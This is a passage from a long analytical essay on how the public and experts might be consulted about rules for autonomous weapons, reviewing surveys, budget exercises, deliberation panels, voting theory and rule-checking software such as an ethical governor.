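In the 2020 Ipsos poll, opponents outnumbered supporters in all seven countries covered by both surveys. People may have changed their minds after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the two questions also differed. Ipsos asked about weapons that select and attack targets in war, while Jungherr and colleagues asked about a "defense system" acting against enemy units on a battlefield. They expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have revealed more principled opposition.

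They asked separately whether people expected AI to help the economy, governments, political parties and humanity as a whole. Those expectations predicted approval of the fully autonomous system about four times as strongly as principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted disapproval. This is their most awkward finding for anyone who wants to base policy on polls. People who saw greater risks in AI were also somewhat more likely to approve, perhaps because they feared that an enemy would get it first. The survey took place at one moment, so it cannot establish causes, but it suggests that people's approval of a weapon depends a good deal on what they think of AI in civilian life. Those opinions are a poor guide to how close to a farmhouse the weapon should be allowed to strike.

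### Giving people a budget

People can tell a pollster that a human should always decide without giving anything up. Participatory value evaluation requires them to make trade-offs. Dutch researchers developed the method to measure how much citizens value public policies, and the Dutch government has used it for decisions on Covid-19, transport and flood protection. Participants see the options a decision-maker has, read what each would do, choose within a limit and explain their choices in writing.

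*Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024) describes the first use of the method on military technology. Between March and May 2023, 1,980 Australians from an online panel designed an autonomous submarine that clears mines and an autonomous drone that drops bombs. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, gender and education.

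Before the design tasks, participants said whether they supported developing technologies that can detect and strike a target with little or no human intervention. Fifty-four per cent supported it, 25 per cent opposed it unless the machines were better than humans at detecting and striking targets, 8 per cent opposed it even then, and 13 per cent did not know.

These answers separate Arkin's position from Heyns's, which most polls do not. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, two-thirds of opponents, or about 40 per cent of all respondents, said that machines should not be allowed to kill. In Australia, only 8 per cent stayed opposed when told to assume that the machine was better. The gap probably has several causes. Ipsos let people give more than one reason, and some who said that machines should not kill may have been thinking mainly of mistakes. The Australian question was about developing technologies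 and did not mention killing. The share of people who object absolutely may well lie between the two figures.

In the design tasks, the researchers set a price for every feature with the help of experts. The budget covered at most about a quarter of everything on offer, and the website rejected any design over budget.

The submarine was allowed to detonate a mine by itself if it was 99 per cent certain of the identification. Participants could move four sliders, each with four positions, to buy more human control, sonar sensors, batteries or parts from Australia and its allies. On human control, 31 per cent left the submarine fully autonomous, 61 per cent required permission when it was less than 99 per cent certain, 6 per cent always required permission, and 1 per cent added hourly monitoring. Participants spent more readily on local parts and better sensors.

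Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues then used a statistical method to group participants by their patterns of choice. The largest cluster, 69 per cent of participants, spread its money over all four features. Another 15 per cent spent heavily on batteries and sensors and hardly anything on human control. A cluster of 8 per cent put human control far ahead of everything else. The remaining 9 per cent bought almost nothing. The researchers suggest that some of these people had trouble with the sliders, wanted none of the features or did not take the survey seriously. Some may also have objected to the machine, but the data cannot show how many.

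The drone had a record of hitting the intended target in 98 per cent of cases. Participants could buy any of seven features, within their budget. The table shows the percentage of participants who bought each feature, overall and in each of the three clusters.

| Feature of the drone | All | Cluster 1 (58% of people) | Cluster 2 (23%) | Cluster 3 (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video recording of bombings | 40 | 42 | 34 | 38 |
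| Emergency communication system | 39 | 28 | 100 | 0 |
| Extra battery power | 32 | 45 | 0 | 29 |
| Human-assisted decisions | 28 | 0 | 42 | 99 |
| Limits on where it can fly | 26 | 30 | 16 | 23 |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18 | 25 | 0 | 18 |
| Ability to work in a swarm | 10 | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| *Supported such systems when asked directly* | 54 | 59 | 49 | 46 |

In the largest cluster, 30 per cent of people had said they opposed autonomous systems, but a few minutes later nobody in the cluster chose human-assisted decisions. In the third cluster, almost half had supported autonomous systems, but nearly everybody chose human-assisted decisions. People's answers to the direct question were therefore a weak guide to the machines they designed.

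Because participants had a limited budget, we cannot safely conclude from the 28 per cent that most Australians do not mind a bomber without human control. The seven percentages add up to 193, so the average participant bought about two features. If all seven had been equally popular, each would have scored about 28 per cent. Human-assisted decisions were therefore about as popular as the average feature at the price the experts had set, and might have ranked higher at a lower price. The figure is compatible with the 79 per cent of Americans who wanted a human to make every final decision, because those Americans did not have to give up another feature, such as a battery, in exchange.

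The written explanations are at least as useful as the percentages. Participants often wanted a person involved when the drone would fly over places where people live, and one worried that it might bomb "a party boat or something". Many thought the submarine needed less supervision because its mistakes would happen deep underwater. Of those who left the submarine fully autonomous, 23 per cent bought human-assisted decisions for the drone. These people were judging where the weapon would be used and what was at stake more than autonomy itself, much as the ICRC does when it asks for limits on where such weapons operate.

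The explanations also show that some of the participants' choices are easy to misread. The survey offered video recording as a way to hold people accountable. Some participants mentioned war crimes, but many wanted to check that the drone had hit the right target, settle disputes or improve the next model. Several people chose the emergency communication system because phones had failed them during bushfires or because reception is poor in the outback. Its 39 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how participants thought the drone should treat the people below it.

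### Who chose the options

Participants in a survey like this can express a value only if the list includes a matching feature. For the Australian study, the researchers drew up the list with an anonymous online focus group of engineers, legal and ethical scholars, and people from non-governmental organisations. The group also proposed the two machines. It was reasonably broad, and broader than many groups that design weapons, but it left out some important choices.

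Participants could not decide that the drone should not exist. Someone who shared Heyns's view could only refuse to buy features, which left the most autonomous version in place, or pay to improve a weapon they thought should be banned. Participants also could not forbid attacks on people, demand better than 98 per cent accuracy or decide what the drone should do after losing its radio link. Any money they spent on the clasp for spreading seeds was unavailable for human control.

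The Australian government paid for the research through a defence research centre, which might raise suspicion of a bias towards accepting the weapons. One participant suspected the opposite, that the organisers wanted to show that people do not want autonomous drones. The results show no sign of dishonesty in either direction, and the researchers published the participant's complaint. They also acknowledged that the survey was poorly suited to some people with disabilities, and that they had tried without success to discuss the design with groups that such surveys often overlook. The results give good support to their conclusion that a debate confined to human control can miss the public's interest in reliability, verification and getting the machine back. The study cannot show how people would rank human control against a ban, because it did not include a ban as an option.

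A ministry could correct most of this cheaply. It could add "do not build this" as an option that costs nothing, and let medical workers and survivors of drone attacks propose features. It could also give randomly chosen groups different prices to see how much the result depended on the prices the experts set.

### Asking experts to discuss and rank again

Polls and budget surveys record what people think on their own, usually within minutes of first hearing about the subject. Deliberation gives people time to hear one another's views. Ilse Verdiesen and Virginia Dignum, then at Delft University of Technology, tested deliberation about autonomous weapons with two online panels. They used a value deliberation process that Klara Pigmans had developed at Delft and tried at a citizens' summit in Rotterdam in 2017.

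Verdiesen and Dignum invited 33 experts, and 14 took part, in groups of six and eight. Two people filled in a questionnaire at the wrong time, which left 12 usable sets of answers. About a quarter of the experts worked for the Dutch defence ministry and a third were researchers. The rest were policymakers, people from industry and one person from a non-governmental organisation.

Three days before the discussion, the experts read a scenario in which soldiers are clearing a road of home-made bombs while an autonomous aircraft with missiles protects them. The aircraft detects movement behind a large rock, 300 metres from the soldiers, at a point where the road narrows. The experts wrote down one advantage and one disadvantage of each way the aircraft might respond, then ranked six options from most to least acceptable.

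At the online session, participants looked at each option again and picked the values it involved from a list of 16 that included safety, human dignity and proportionality, and noted whether the option promoted or threatened each one. Then they discussed the values, ranked the options a second time and talked about how the process had affected them. Verdiesen and Dignum combined the individual rankings by adding up each option's positions.

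| Option | What the aircraft does | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| B | Recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| E | Identifies three enemy fighters by their faces with 99% confidence and asks the commander's permission to attack | 3 | 3 |
| D | Identifies the three fighters in the same way and attacks by itself | 5 | 4 |
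| C | Recognises the weapons and attacks by itself | 4 | 5 |
| F | None of the options is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The experts preferred a warning to an attack, and an attack with permission to one without. The only change in their ranking after the discussion was that they now preferred an aircraft that identified the people before attacking by itself to one that had only recognised their weapons. Most of the experts said that they had not changed their rankings, or had not meant to. Verdiesen and Dignum concluded that the discussion had probably influenced some of them without their noticing.

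That is possible, but the evidence is weak. With 12 people, one or two small changes could swap two neighbouring options, and people who rank six things twice in a week will often differ slightly the second time. A comparison group that ranked the options twice without discussion would have shown how often this happens. The published questionnaire also lists the options for ranking in the order A, B, E, D, C, F, the same order the experts arrived at in the second round. If they saw the list in that order on their screens, some may have left part of it unchanged.

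The discussion was more informative than the rankings. One participant was deeply uncomfortable with the image recognition and worried about privacy. A specialist in computer vision thought that 99 per cent confidence was too uncertain and made the system harder to understand, while military participants without that expertise took the same number as a sign of reliability. In a poll, the specialist and the military participants could have agreed to a "99 per cent threshold" without discovering that they understood it in opposite ways. A ministry needs to know about that disagreement before it writes such a number into a contract.

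Option F at least let participants reject every use of the weapon, which the Australian budget survey did not. But the organisers wrote all six options in advance, whereas the original method lets participants help write them. Verdiesen and Dignum accept that participants therefore could not add another option. Option F finished last, but the group included at most one campaigner, so we can infer almost nothing from that about how many people outside the group would choose it. Verdiesen and Dignum do not expect discussion to bring supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to agree. They think it can help each side understand the other, and suggest holding such sessions before the UN talks in Geneva.

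### From a value to a setting

Engineers need specific numbers, which a list of values such as safety and dignity does not provide. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values* (2025), Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch organisation behind the proposed division of roles between legislature and commander, describe a way to get from values to numbers. They tried it on a medical app that estimates whether a patient with a chronic lung disease is about to get worse, and recommends care at home, medication or a call to a doctor.

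In a first workshop, three participants discussed short stories about dilemmas that the app might cause, and the researchers drew ten values from the discussion. The researchers broke three of these values down into measurable factors. For patient well-being, these included pain and stress, and each factor had a five-point scale.

A second workshop brought together a pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also had the disease. They chose the three factors that mattered most and placed them on a game board, leaving larger gaps where one mattered much more than the next. They then put coloured chips on each scale to mark which recommendation was acceptable at each level. Finally, they considered unusual cases and combinations of factors. For combinations, they decided that the most cautious recommendation should apply, so a single factor at a worrying level was enough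 to send the patient to a doctor.

For the anti-tank drone, the factors might be the software's confidence, the number of people near the target and the time since the last radio contact. The chips could stand for attacking, leaving the decision to a person and turning back. If the group adopted the same rule of caution, the drone would turn back when it detected a crowd, even if its software was very confident that the target was a tank. An engineer could work with that result far more easily than with a statement that the drone should respect human life.

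The participants also improved the researchers' list by adding shortness of breath, which the researchers had missed, and by refusing to let a shortage of medical staff affect a patient's care. Weapons designers should expect similar corrections and leave some cards blank for them. But three people cannot settle a threshold for a country, and this trial concerned patients who would benefit from an app, not people whom a weapon might kill. Ziegfeld and colleagues leave open how to turn the workshop's results into a mathematical model and how to reconcile groups whose priorities conflict.

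### Whether one set of values fits every country

Even if people in different countries choose the same values, they may mean different things by them. Wyatt and Galliott (2021), in *An Empirical Examination of the Impact of Cross-Cultural Perspectives*, tested this with a survey of scholars and policymakers concerned with the Asia-Pacific. They contacted about 132 people in the first half of 2021 and received 48 responses, including 10 from Australia, 10 from the United States and 20 from South-East Asia.

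The respondents read about an autonomous system that was working within the manufacturer's specifications when an error made it attack a civilian vehicle. They ranked those who might bear responsibility, including the manufacturer, the designer, the commander who had ordered the system into use, the politicians who paid for it and the lawyers who reviewed it. Of all respondents, 57 per cent put the manufacturer among the three most responsible, 56 per cent the designer and 47 per cent the commander.

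Blame varied by country. Most Australians put the designers near the top, and none gave the commander the most blame. About two-thirds of the Indonesians and Singaporeans placed the commander in their top three. Politicians were in the top three for 75 per cent of Singaporeans and 67 per cent of Indonesians, but for only 30 per cent of Australians and 44 per cent of Americans.

Wyatt and Galliott describe how this could affect a design team told to build in accountability. An Australian team might concentrate on quality control and technical standards for the manufacturer, while an Indonesian one might improve the training and legal supervision of commanders. Both could honestly report that they had done what a treaty required, yet each might think the other had failed.

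The argument is good, but the survey is too small to establish the national differences. The published percentages suggest that only about 34 people answered the question about blame, so "75 per cent of Singaporeans" may mean three people out of four. The respondents were also mostly men with doctorates, and Wyatt and Galliott rightly warn against treating them as representative of the public. They add that the answers may reflect differences in national law more than in culture.

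The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues in early 2026 suggests more common ground. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI lay between countries, and the rest lay between people in the same country. The survey measured approval, while Wyatt and Galliott asked what a value requires in practice, so both findings could be true. For now, a ministry has more reason to worry about disagreement among its own citizens than about differences between national cultures. Allies who plan to share a weapon should still compare what they mean by a word like "accountability" before they write it into a specification.

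### Which method suits which decision

A representative poll suits the broadest decisions, such as whether a country should have autonomous weapons at all or allow them to attack people. The pollster should name the target, test several wordings on different groups and publish all the results. The questions should also separate people who would accept a more accurate machine from those who would not accept any, because a ministry can use test results to answer only the first group's objection. A poll is a bad way to choose a confidence threshold, since hardly anyone can picture the difference between 98 and 99 per cent.

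Participatory value evaluation suits decisions about how to use limited money, weight or battery power. If a drone cannot carry both a better camera for spotting bystanders and a recorder for investigators, this kind of budget survey can show which one the public would give up, and why. The survey should leave out absolute prohibitions, because people will not trade away something they regard as a red line.

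Deliberation is the best of the three methods for questions about thresholds, lost radio contact and words that different professions understand differently. The group should include people who know what the weapon's mistakes look like in practice, such as medical workers from war zones. Because the group will be small, its reasons deserve more weight than its votes. A ministry could first use deliberation to find out which choices matter and how to describe them, then put those choices to a large sample of people.

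The people who live under these weapons are almost absent from this research. The 28 countries in the Ipsos poll of 2020 included Israel and Russia but not Ukraine. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes a later poll of 20,025 adults that also left out Ukraine. Jungherr and colleagues say they did not cover active conflict zones. About a third of the experts on the Dutch panels had seen war or been in a conflict zone, but they took part as specialists, not as civilians who had been at risk.

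Surveying people who live under attack is difficult but possible. Janina Dill, Marnie Howlett and Carl Müller-Crepon surveyed Ukrainians in July 2022, five months into the full-scale invasion, about the costs they would accept to resist Russia. For a 2012 report, law clinics at Stanford and New York University interviewed dozens of survivors and witnesses of American drone strikes in Pakistan, some of whom had become afraid to attend funerals. Those drones had human pilots, but similar interviews could cover autonomous ones.

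People in Zaporizhzhia have reason to want a machine that shoots down Shahed drones as fast as possible, and to fear one that picks its own target at a petrol station. Researchers could survey the same people there about both, and the answers might surprise campaigners and ministries.

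## Combining conflicting moral views into one set of rules

A ministry that asks people what they value will find that they disagree, but a drone can carry only one set of rules. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) points out that designers who promise to follow society's views still have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Society has no single view, and combining the same opinions in different ways can produce machines that follow different rules. Designers cannot leave these decisions to the machine, because somebody has to set up its decision process before it can run.

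### A majority that goes round in a circle

In an invented example, an army is choosing among three designs for a drone to protect its patrols. The warning drone (W) only alerts the soldiers. The permission drone (P) fires if an officer agrees. The veto drone (V) picks its own target and fires unless an officer stops it within a few seconds, so it is the only autonomous weapon of the three.

Three groups of equal size have a say. The medics prefer W to P and P to V, because they trust a drone less the more freely it can fire. The officers prefer P to V and V to W, because they want an armed drone, ideally under their own control. The infantry prefer V to W and W to P. They think an armed drone that has to wait for the officer is worse than an unarmed one, because a patrol would come to rely on it and then lose its help when jamming cut its link to the officer.

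If the groups vote on the designs in pairs, W beats P with the votes of the medics and infantry. P beats V with the votes of the medics and officers. But V beats W with the votes of the officers and infantry. Whichever drone the army buys, two of the three groups would have preferred the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this kind of cycle in 1785.

The chair of the meeting can exploit this cycle by choosing which two options the groups vote on first. If they start with W and P, W wins and then loses to V. Starting with P and V makes W the final winner, and starting with V and W makes P the final winner. The groups' preferences are the same in all three cases, and a majority decides every vote.

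The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot occur if people see the options as lying along one line, here from less autonomy to more, and like an option less the further it is from their favourite. The infantry break this pattern by preferring both ends to the middle. If a better radio led them to rank P above W, P would beat both of its rivals, so improving the radio might help more than finding a better voting rule.

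### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based on rankings can escape this kind of trouble entirely. The theorem applies when two or more people rank at least three options and the rule has to turn their rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. Arrow set four conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings that people might submit.
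- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

No rule can meet all four. Pairwise majority voting meets the last three, but it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a points system that breaks the third condition, which is the least obvious. Half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. With four points for a first place, three for a second and so on, x beats y by 6 to 5. If u and v drop out, y beats x by 3 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. A manufacturer could therefore help its favourite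 design by entering two others that no voter ranks first.

Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that combine rankings of three or more options, without using how strongly people feel. Even then, a rule can work well when people's views happen to fit together. The theorem therefore does not show that groups cannot decide anything, or that all rules are equally bad. For the drone, a ministry relying on rankings has to give up one of the theorem's conditions. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that choosing which properties to keep is itself a moral decision, so a ministry cannot avoid moral responsibility by using a formula. They also question whether a rule should always treat voters alike. For instance, the medics' opinion on what an ambulance looks like probably deserves extra weight.

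### Scores, weights and exaggeration

Suppose each group now scores the designs from 0 to 10.

| | W | P | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medics | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Officers | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Infantry | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | 13 | 14 | **16** |
| Total if the medics count double | **23** | 18 | 16 |
| Total if the officers count double | 13 | **24** | 22 |
| Total if the medics report 9 for P | 13 | **19** | 16 |

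The veto drone wins, and there is no cycle because totals always form a ranking. But adding the scores assumes that ten points from a medic mean as much as ten from a soldier, and nobody knows how to check that. The weights also need a justification. One could argue for counting the medics double because they speak for civilians who might die, or the officers double because they will answer for the strikes, and each choice produces a different drone. The Dutch proposal for a goal function has the same difficulty, though a legislature would at least have to choose the main weights in public.

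Groups can also gain by exaggerating their scores. With honest scores, the medics get the drone they like least. If they guess how the others will vote and report 9 for P instead of 4, P, their second choice, wins with 19. That is the infantry's worst outcome, so they could respond by raising W from 3 to 10, and W would win with 20. If every group gave its second choice a 10, all three designs would tie at 20, and the scores wouldn't help the ministry choose between them.

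A better formula would not eliminate tactical voting. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that any procedure with three or more possible results will sometimes give somebody a reason to vote tactically, unless it involves chance or lets one person dictate. A ministry can still make lying harder by collecting all the scores at once, so that nobody sees the others' first, and by requiring written reasons. A medic who gives an armed drone 9 out of 10 should have to explain why. Tactical voting is also less of a concern in a large random sample of citizens, because each person has little effect on the total.

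People can also manipulate the result without lying about their views. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers attempts to change the society whose values a machine follows, in the extreme case through genocide. A ministry could much more easily split its officers into two groups and count both.

If each group were protected by a veto over the design it finds worst, the medics would strike out V, the officers W and the infantry P, leaving no design. Baum and Slavkovik find the same problem within a single decision, in which a program must delete or keep a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked, burned child. Keeping it has two considerations in its favour and one against, while deleting it has one on each side. A rule that requires two favourable considerations permits only keeping the photograph, but a rule that lets any unfavourable consideration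 act as a veto permits neither choice. They suggest that a machine in this position could take the least objectionable option, ask a person or put off acting. A weapon should hold its fire when every option is vetoed.

An empty list also isn't neutral, because it leaves the army without a drone. That might suit the medics far better than the infantry, so the medics could use their veto more freely. A safer arrangement, based on a 1970 paper by the economist Amartya Sen, lets each group decide only one matter. The medics might decide which vehicles and emblems the drone must treat as protected. But Sen proved that even such narrow powers can lead to a result that everybody likes less than another possible result.

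### A model that votes for everyone

A drone will face situations that nobody scored in advance. Noothigattu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied this problem for self-driving cars. They used data from Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a car with failed brakes should hit.

The process has four steps. First, people compare pairs of outcomes. In this case, 1.3 million people made more than 18 million comparisons. Software then learns a model of each person's preferences from features such as the number and age of the victims. Next, it merges these models into one. Finally, when a car faces a dilemma, the merged model predicts how the population would rank the available options, and a voting rule picks the winner. The car would use this last step only if it had no technical way to avoid a collision and the law did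 not settle the matter.

They also proved that, for the types of model they chose, it hardly matters which voting rule the car uses. The merged model gives each option an average appeal, plus some random variation. The option with the highest average wins, or at least ties for first place, under any rule that treats all voters and all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support.

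This is convenient, but it hides some disagreements instead of resolving them. A model that gives each option a single average cannot represent a cycle. If the software fitted such a model to the rankings of the medics, officers and infantry, it would give W, P and V the same average and report a tie. The ministry ought to know about the cycle, because two-thirds of the people would object to whichever drone it picked, whereas in a real tie it could pick any of them without much regret.

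Companies do similar averaging when they train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that such methods can merge conflicting judgments into one preference and hide how the conflict was settled. It also reports that some training methods provably violate properties that a fair voting rule should have. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes an adapted voting rule that restores some of these properties. An army that wants a language model to suggest targets should ask whose comparisons trained it and what happened to minority views.

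### Bargaining in a moral parliament

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the moral parliament for one person who cannot decide between moral theories. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. In some versions, a lottery weighted by the votes determines the result, so even a theory with few delegates has something to bargain with.

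A ministry could run such a parliament with real groups. Suppose that if the medics, officers and infantry fail to agree, a lottery picks one of the three designs with equal odds. Based on their honest scores, the medics can expect 4.7 points from the lottery, the officers 5.3 and the infantry 4.3. No design gives every group more points than it can expect from the lottery. V comes closest, but it gives the medics no points.

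The delegates therefore have reason to look for a deal that is not on the list. They might agree on a drone that only warns over towns and near hospitals, but over open country fires unless vetoed. If the medics care mostly about towns and the infantry mostly about open country, both could prefer this to the lottery. The officers would want something in return, perhaps a switch that puts the drone into permission mode. A vote on three fixed designs could not have produced this compromise, which also fits the Australian budget survey, in which people cared a lot about where a machine would operate.

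Bargaining has its own faults. Somebody has to allocate the seats, which raises the same question as weighting the scores. A group that loses nothing by delay can hold out for more. The delegates may also strike a deal at the expense of people who have no delegate, such as farmers in the open country. And bargaining doesn't help people who believe it is wrong to trade the thing at all.

### The same rule for different reasons

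People sometimes agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. The American philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for cases where people with different religions or philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. The medics might want a rule against attacking hospitals because patients are helpless, the officers because sparing hospitals is their legal duty, and the infantry because wounded soldiers on both sides deserve care.

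Some evidence suggests that people can agree on moral rules without agreeing on the reasons for them. In the 1970s an American national commission wrote rules for medical experiments on people. Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher who worked with it, recalled that the commissioners usually agreed on what to allow, although they gave different reasons. A ministry could borrow the commission's method by asking groups to judge specific cases before they discuss principles.

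Rawls distinguished such a consensus from a truce, which lasts only while it suits each side. Christof Heyns and Ronald Arkin both supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons, but if the machines became good enough, Arkin's reason would disappear and Heyns's concern for human dignity would remain. Parties that agree on a rule should therefore write down their reasons and what would end the agreement. Otherwise, if one party withdraws because its reasons no longer apply, the others may accuse it of betrayal.

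The method works best for rules that are already fairly easy to accept. It can settle disagreements about hospitals, but probably not whether the army should buy W, P or V.

### Letting arguments decide

In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) describe software they designed to look for an agreement among the parties' arguments. They reject both majority rule and a fixed ranking of the parties.

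Each party first writes down its rules. Some state duties, some permit exceptions, and others define when one thing counts as another. From these rules and the facts of the situation, the software builds arguments and notes which ones defeat which. It then looks for sets of arguments in which, roughly, no argument defeats another and any outside attack is defeated by an argument in the set. If two such sets lead to contradictory duties, there is a dilemma.

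Their main example is a smart speaker, made by a company registered in Norway, that overhears a serious threat to society. The software tries up to four steps:

1. It considers each party alone. The legal rules require the speaker to obey the law, the manufacturer's rules tell it to collect data without permission, and the user's rules tell it to protect privacy. The user also has a rule in favour of reporting threats, but the privacy rule defeats it. The three answers conflict.
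2. It puts all the arguments together, so that one party's argument can defeat another's. Two answers survive. The speaker should either collect the data and report the threat, or protect the user's privacy.
3. It combines rules from different parties into new arguments. The manufacturer's rules say that registering in Norway counts as doing business there, and the legal rules say that businesses there must follow European data protection law. Together they create a duty that neither set of rules produces alone. Here this makes matters worse, because three answers now survive.
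4. It applies priority rules of its own. The law outranks the manufacturer when a device collects data, and outranks the user when there is a grave danger. One answer remains, which is to obey the law, including the data protection law, and report the threat.

In a variation, the legal rules allow the speaker not to protect the user's privacy, and the third step settles the matter without ranking the parties.

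The third step could be valuable for a weapon. Suppose the medics have a rule that a pickup truck carrying wounded people counts as an ambulance, and the officers have a rule against firing on ambulances. The truck is protected only when the two rules are combined. The groups can reach this conclusion while still disagreeing about W, P and V, because they are discussing one situation rather than a whole design. The software can also explain its answer by listing the winning arguments and the ones they defeated. Liao and colleagues suggest that it could do the job of Arkin's ethical governor, a component that blocks an attack unless it meets encoded legal and ethical constraints, but with rules from several parties instead of one.

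Liao and colleagues leave the most difficult question open, because they assume the priority rules in the fourth step. Whoever writes those rules decides which party wins when argument fails. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, an earlier version of the work, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) admitted that they did not know how to rank the values involved. In their example, a house with sensors catches a teenager smoking marijuana. Under one formal way of comparing values, the house should call the police, while under another, calling and not calling are equally good. They also noticed that a party that submits its rules last, after reading everyone else's, may have an unfair advantage.

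The method can also be slow, because the number of possible answers can grow exponentially from one step to the next. For urgent decisions, Liao and colleagues suggest working through the steps until a deadline and using the best answer so far. A drone about to fire might run out of time before it considered the argument that the truck was an ambulance. If a dilemma remains unresolved after all four steps, one of their options is to let the machine choose, which would be a bad default for a weapon.

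According to a short summary of *The Jiminy Advisor*, the software is meant to run inside the device because the parties may change during the device's lifetime. An army would do better to run it at the ministry months before deployment, when there is time to finish every step and ask the parties about any remaining dilemma. So far the evidence for the method consists of proofs and worked examples.

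### People who reject the weapon altogether

The example could also include a fourth group, campaigners who want the army to have no such drone, not even one that only warns, because they expect somebody to arm it later. They give all three designs 0, so the totals stay at 13, 14 and 16, and V still wins, as it would if the campaigners had not taken part.

Averaging works when everyone wants some version of the weapon but disagrees about the settings. For example, people who want a confidence threshold of 95 per cent might compromise on 97 with people who want 99. But the view that the weapon should never be used can't be averaged with these positions, because it doesn't specify a threshold.

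If "no drone" is added to the list, the campaigners can give it 10 points, but it will win only if others support it too. They could fairly reply that 10 out of 10 understates an absolute objection. Seth Baum discusses such protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything, and notes that software might measure them as infinitely strong. A single infinite score would decide the outcome, but two opposing ones would make the total undefined. This could happen if a soldier's parents felt just as absolutely that no conscript should die doing a job that a machine could do. Capping the scores would make the total calculable but misrepresent what these people believe.

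The legislature could first vote on whether to build the weapon at all, before anyone discusses its settings. This is the only one of the usual remedies that gives the campaigners a chance to win. With only two options, a simple majority vote can't produce a cycle, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, and nobody gains by misstating their preference. But voters don't yet know which settings the weapon will have, so the medics might vote to build a drone because they expect W, and then get V. The legislature should therefore vote again once the rules are final, with cancellation still possible, although by then the ministry will have spent money and will not want to stop.

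Even if the campaigners lose, red lines can give them limits that no later bargain may remove. Red lines come before any scoring, much as the law comes before the vote in Noothigattu and colleagues' design. But they can decide the outcome. In the original example, a ban on V leaves W and P, and W wins by two groups to one. A ban on P would make V the winner, and a ban on W would make P the winner. Anyone who can predict the votes can choose a red line that produces the result they want, so the parties should settle the red lines before they see the scores, and for reasons that do not depend on who would win. Some campaigners will still refuse to help because they think writing limits for a weapon makes it respectable, and the ministry should not treat their absence as consent.

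Recording dissent is the easiest option to adopt, but it also changes the least. The final report prints the objectors' reasons in their own words and says how many people share them. This stops the ministry from claiming an agreement that never existed, and it gives a later legislature an argument to return to. By itself, it can easily become a way to console the objectors without changing the rules. It would mean more if it came with a right to reopen the question, for example when the weapon kills civilians or the ministry wants to relax a red line.

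Britain used all three remedies for research on human embryos, which some people also reject absolutely. In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing the research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. Three members opposed all such research, and the report printed their dissent. In 1990 members of Parliament voted, without party instructions, on whether to ban the research or permit it under licence. They chose to permit it, and the law included the 14-day limit and a right for staff to refuse to take part. Legislators can still change a limit set in statute, and in 2024 the country's fertility regulator recommended extending this one to 28 days.

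The objectors lost that vote, but they had a real chance to win it, and the law still limited what they opposed. Objectors to an autonomous weapon could reasonably ask for the same, but people in other countries, who have no vote, would need something more.

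## Writing the rules into the weapon and checking that it follows them

Once the parties have agreed on rules, engineers have to turn them into software, and somebody has to check that the drone follows them. Either step can fail. The rule "spare the wounded" doesn't specify what a wounded person looks like on camera, and a drone that follows a rule in a simulator may break it in fog.

### Blocking an attack or weighing it

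Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is software that sits between the program that plans an attack and the weapon itself. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presents a design, a prototype and a demonstration. The governor holds a list of constraints, each written in formal logic with a plain-language description. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on striking cemeteries, and others are obligations from the rules of engagement, which specify what the machine has been sent to attack.

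The governor permits an attack only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. The governor also estimates the harm to bystanders and looks for a weapon and an aiming point that would reduce it. Arkin and colleagues explain that if the governor blocks the attack, it tells the planning program to find another way and alerts the operator to the possible breach. One demonstration recreated a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, in which American forces did not fire on a large group of Taliban fighters because the fighters were standing in a cemetery.

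When a prohibition conflicts with an obligation, the prohibition takes precedence, and when no obligation applies, the weapon does nothing. These defaults are sensible, but there is still a danger that nobody thought to write a prohibition the weapon needs. If a drone has orders to attack armed men, and its list of prohibitions doesn't mention wedding guests who fire rifles into the air, the governor may allow an attack on them.

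Elands and colleagues at TNO prefer a goal function for this reason. They argue that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and that when rules conflict, somebody has to trade one aim against another. A goal function always produces an answer, because it gives every possible outcome a score. In an invented example, destroying a tank earns 10 points and killing a civilian loses 40 or 50, depending on what the legislature decided.

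| What the drone does | Chance of destroying the tank | Chance of killing a civilian | Score at 40 | Score at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks now, in a village | 90% | 10% | **5.0** | 4.0 |
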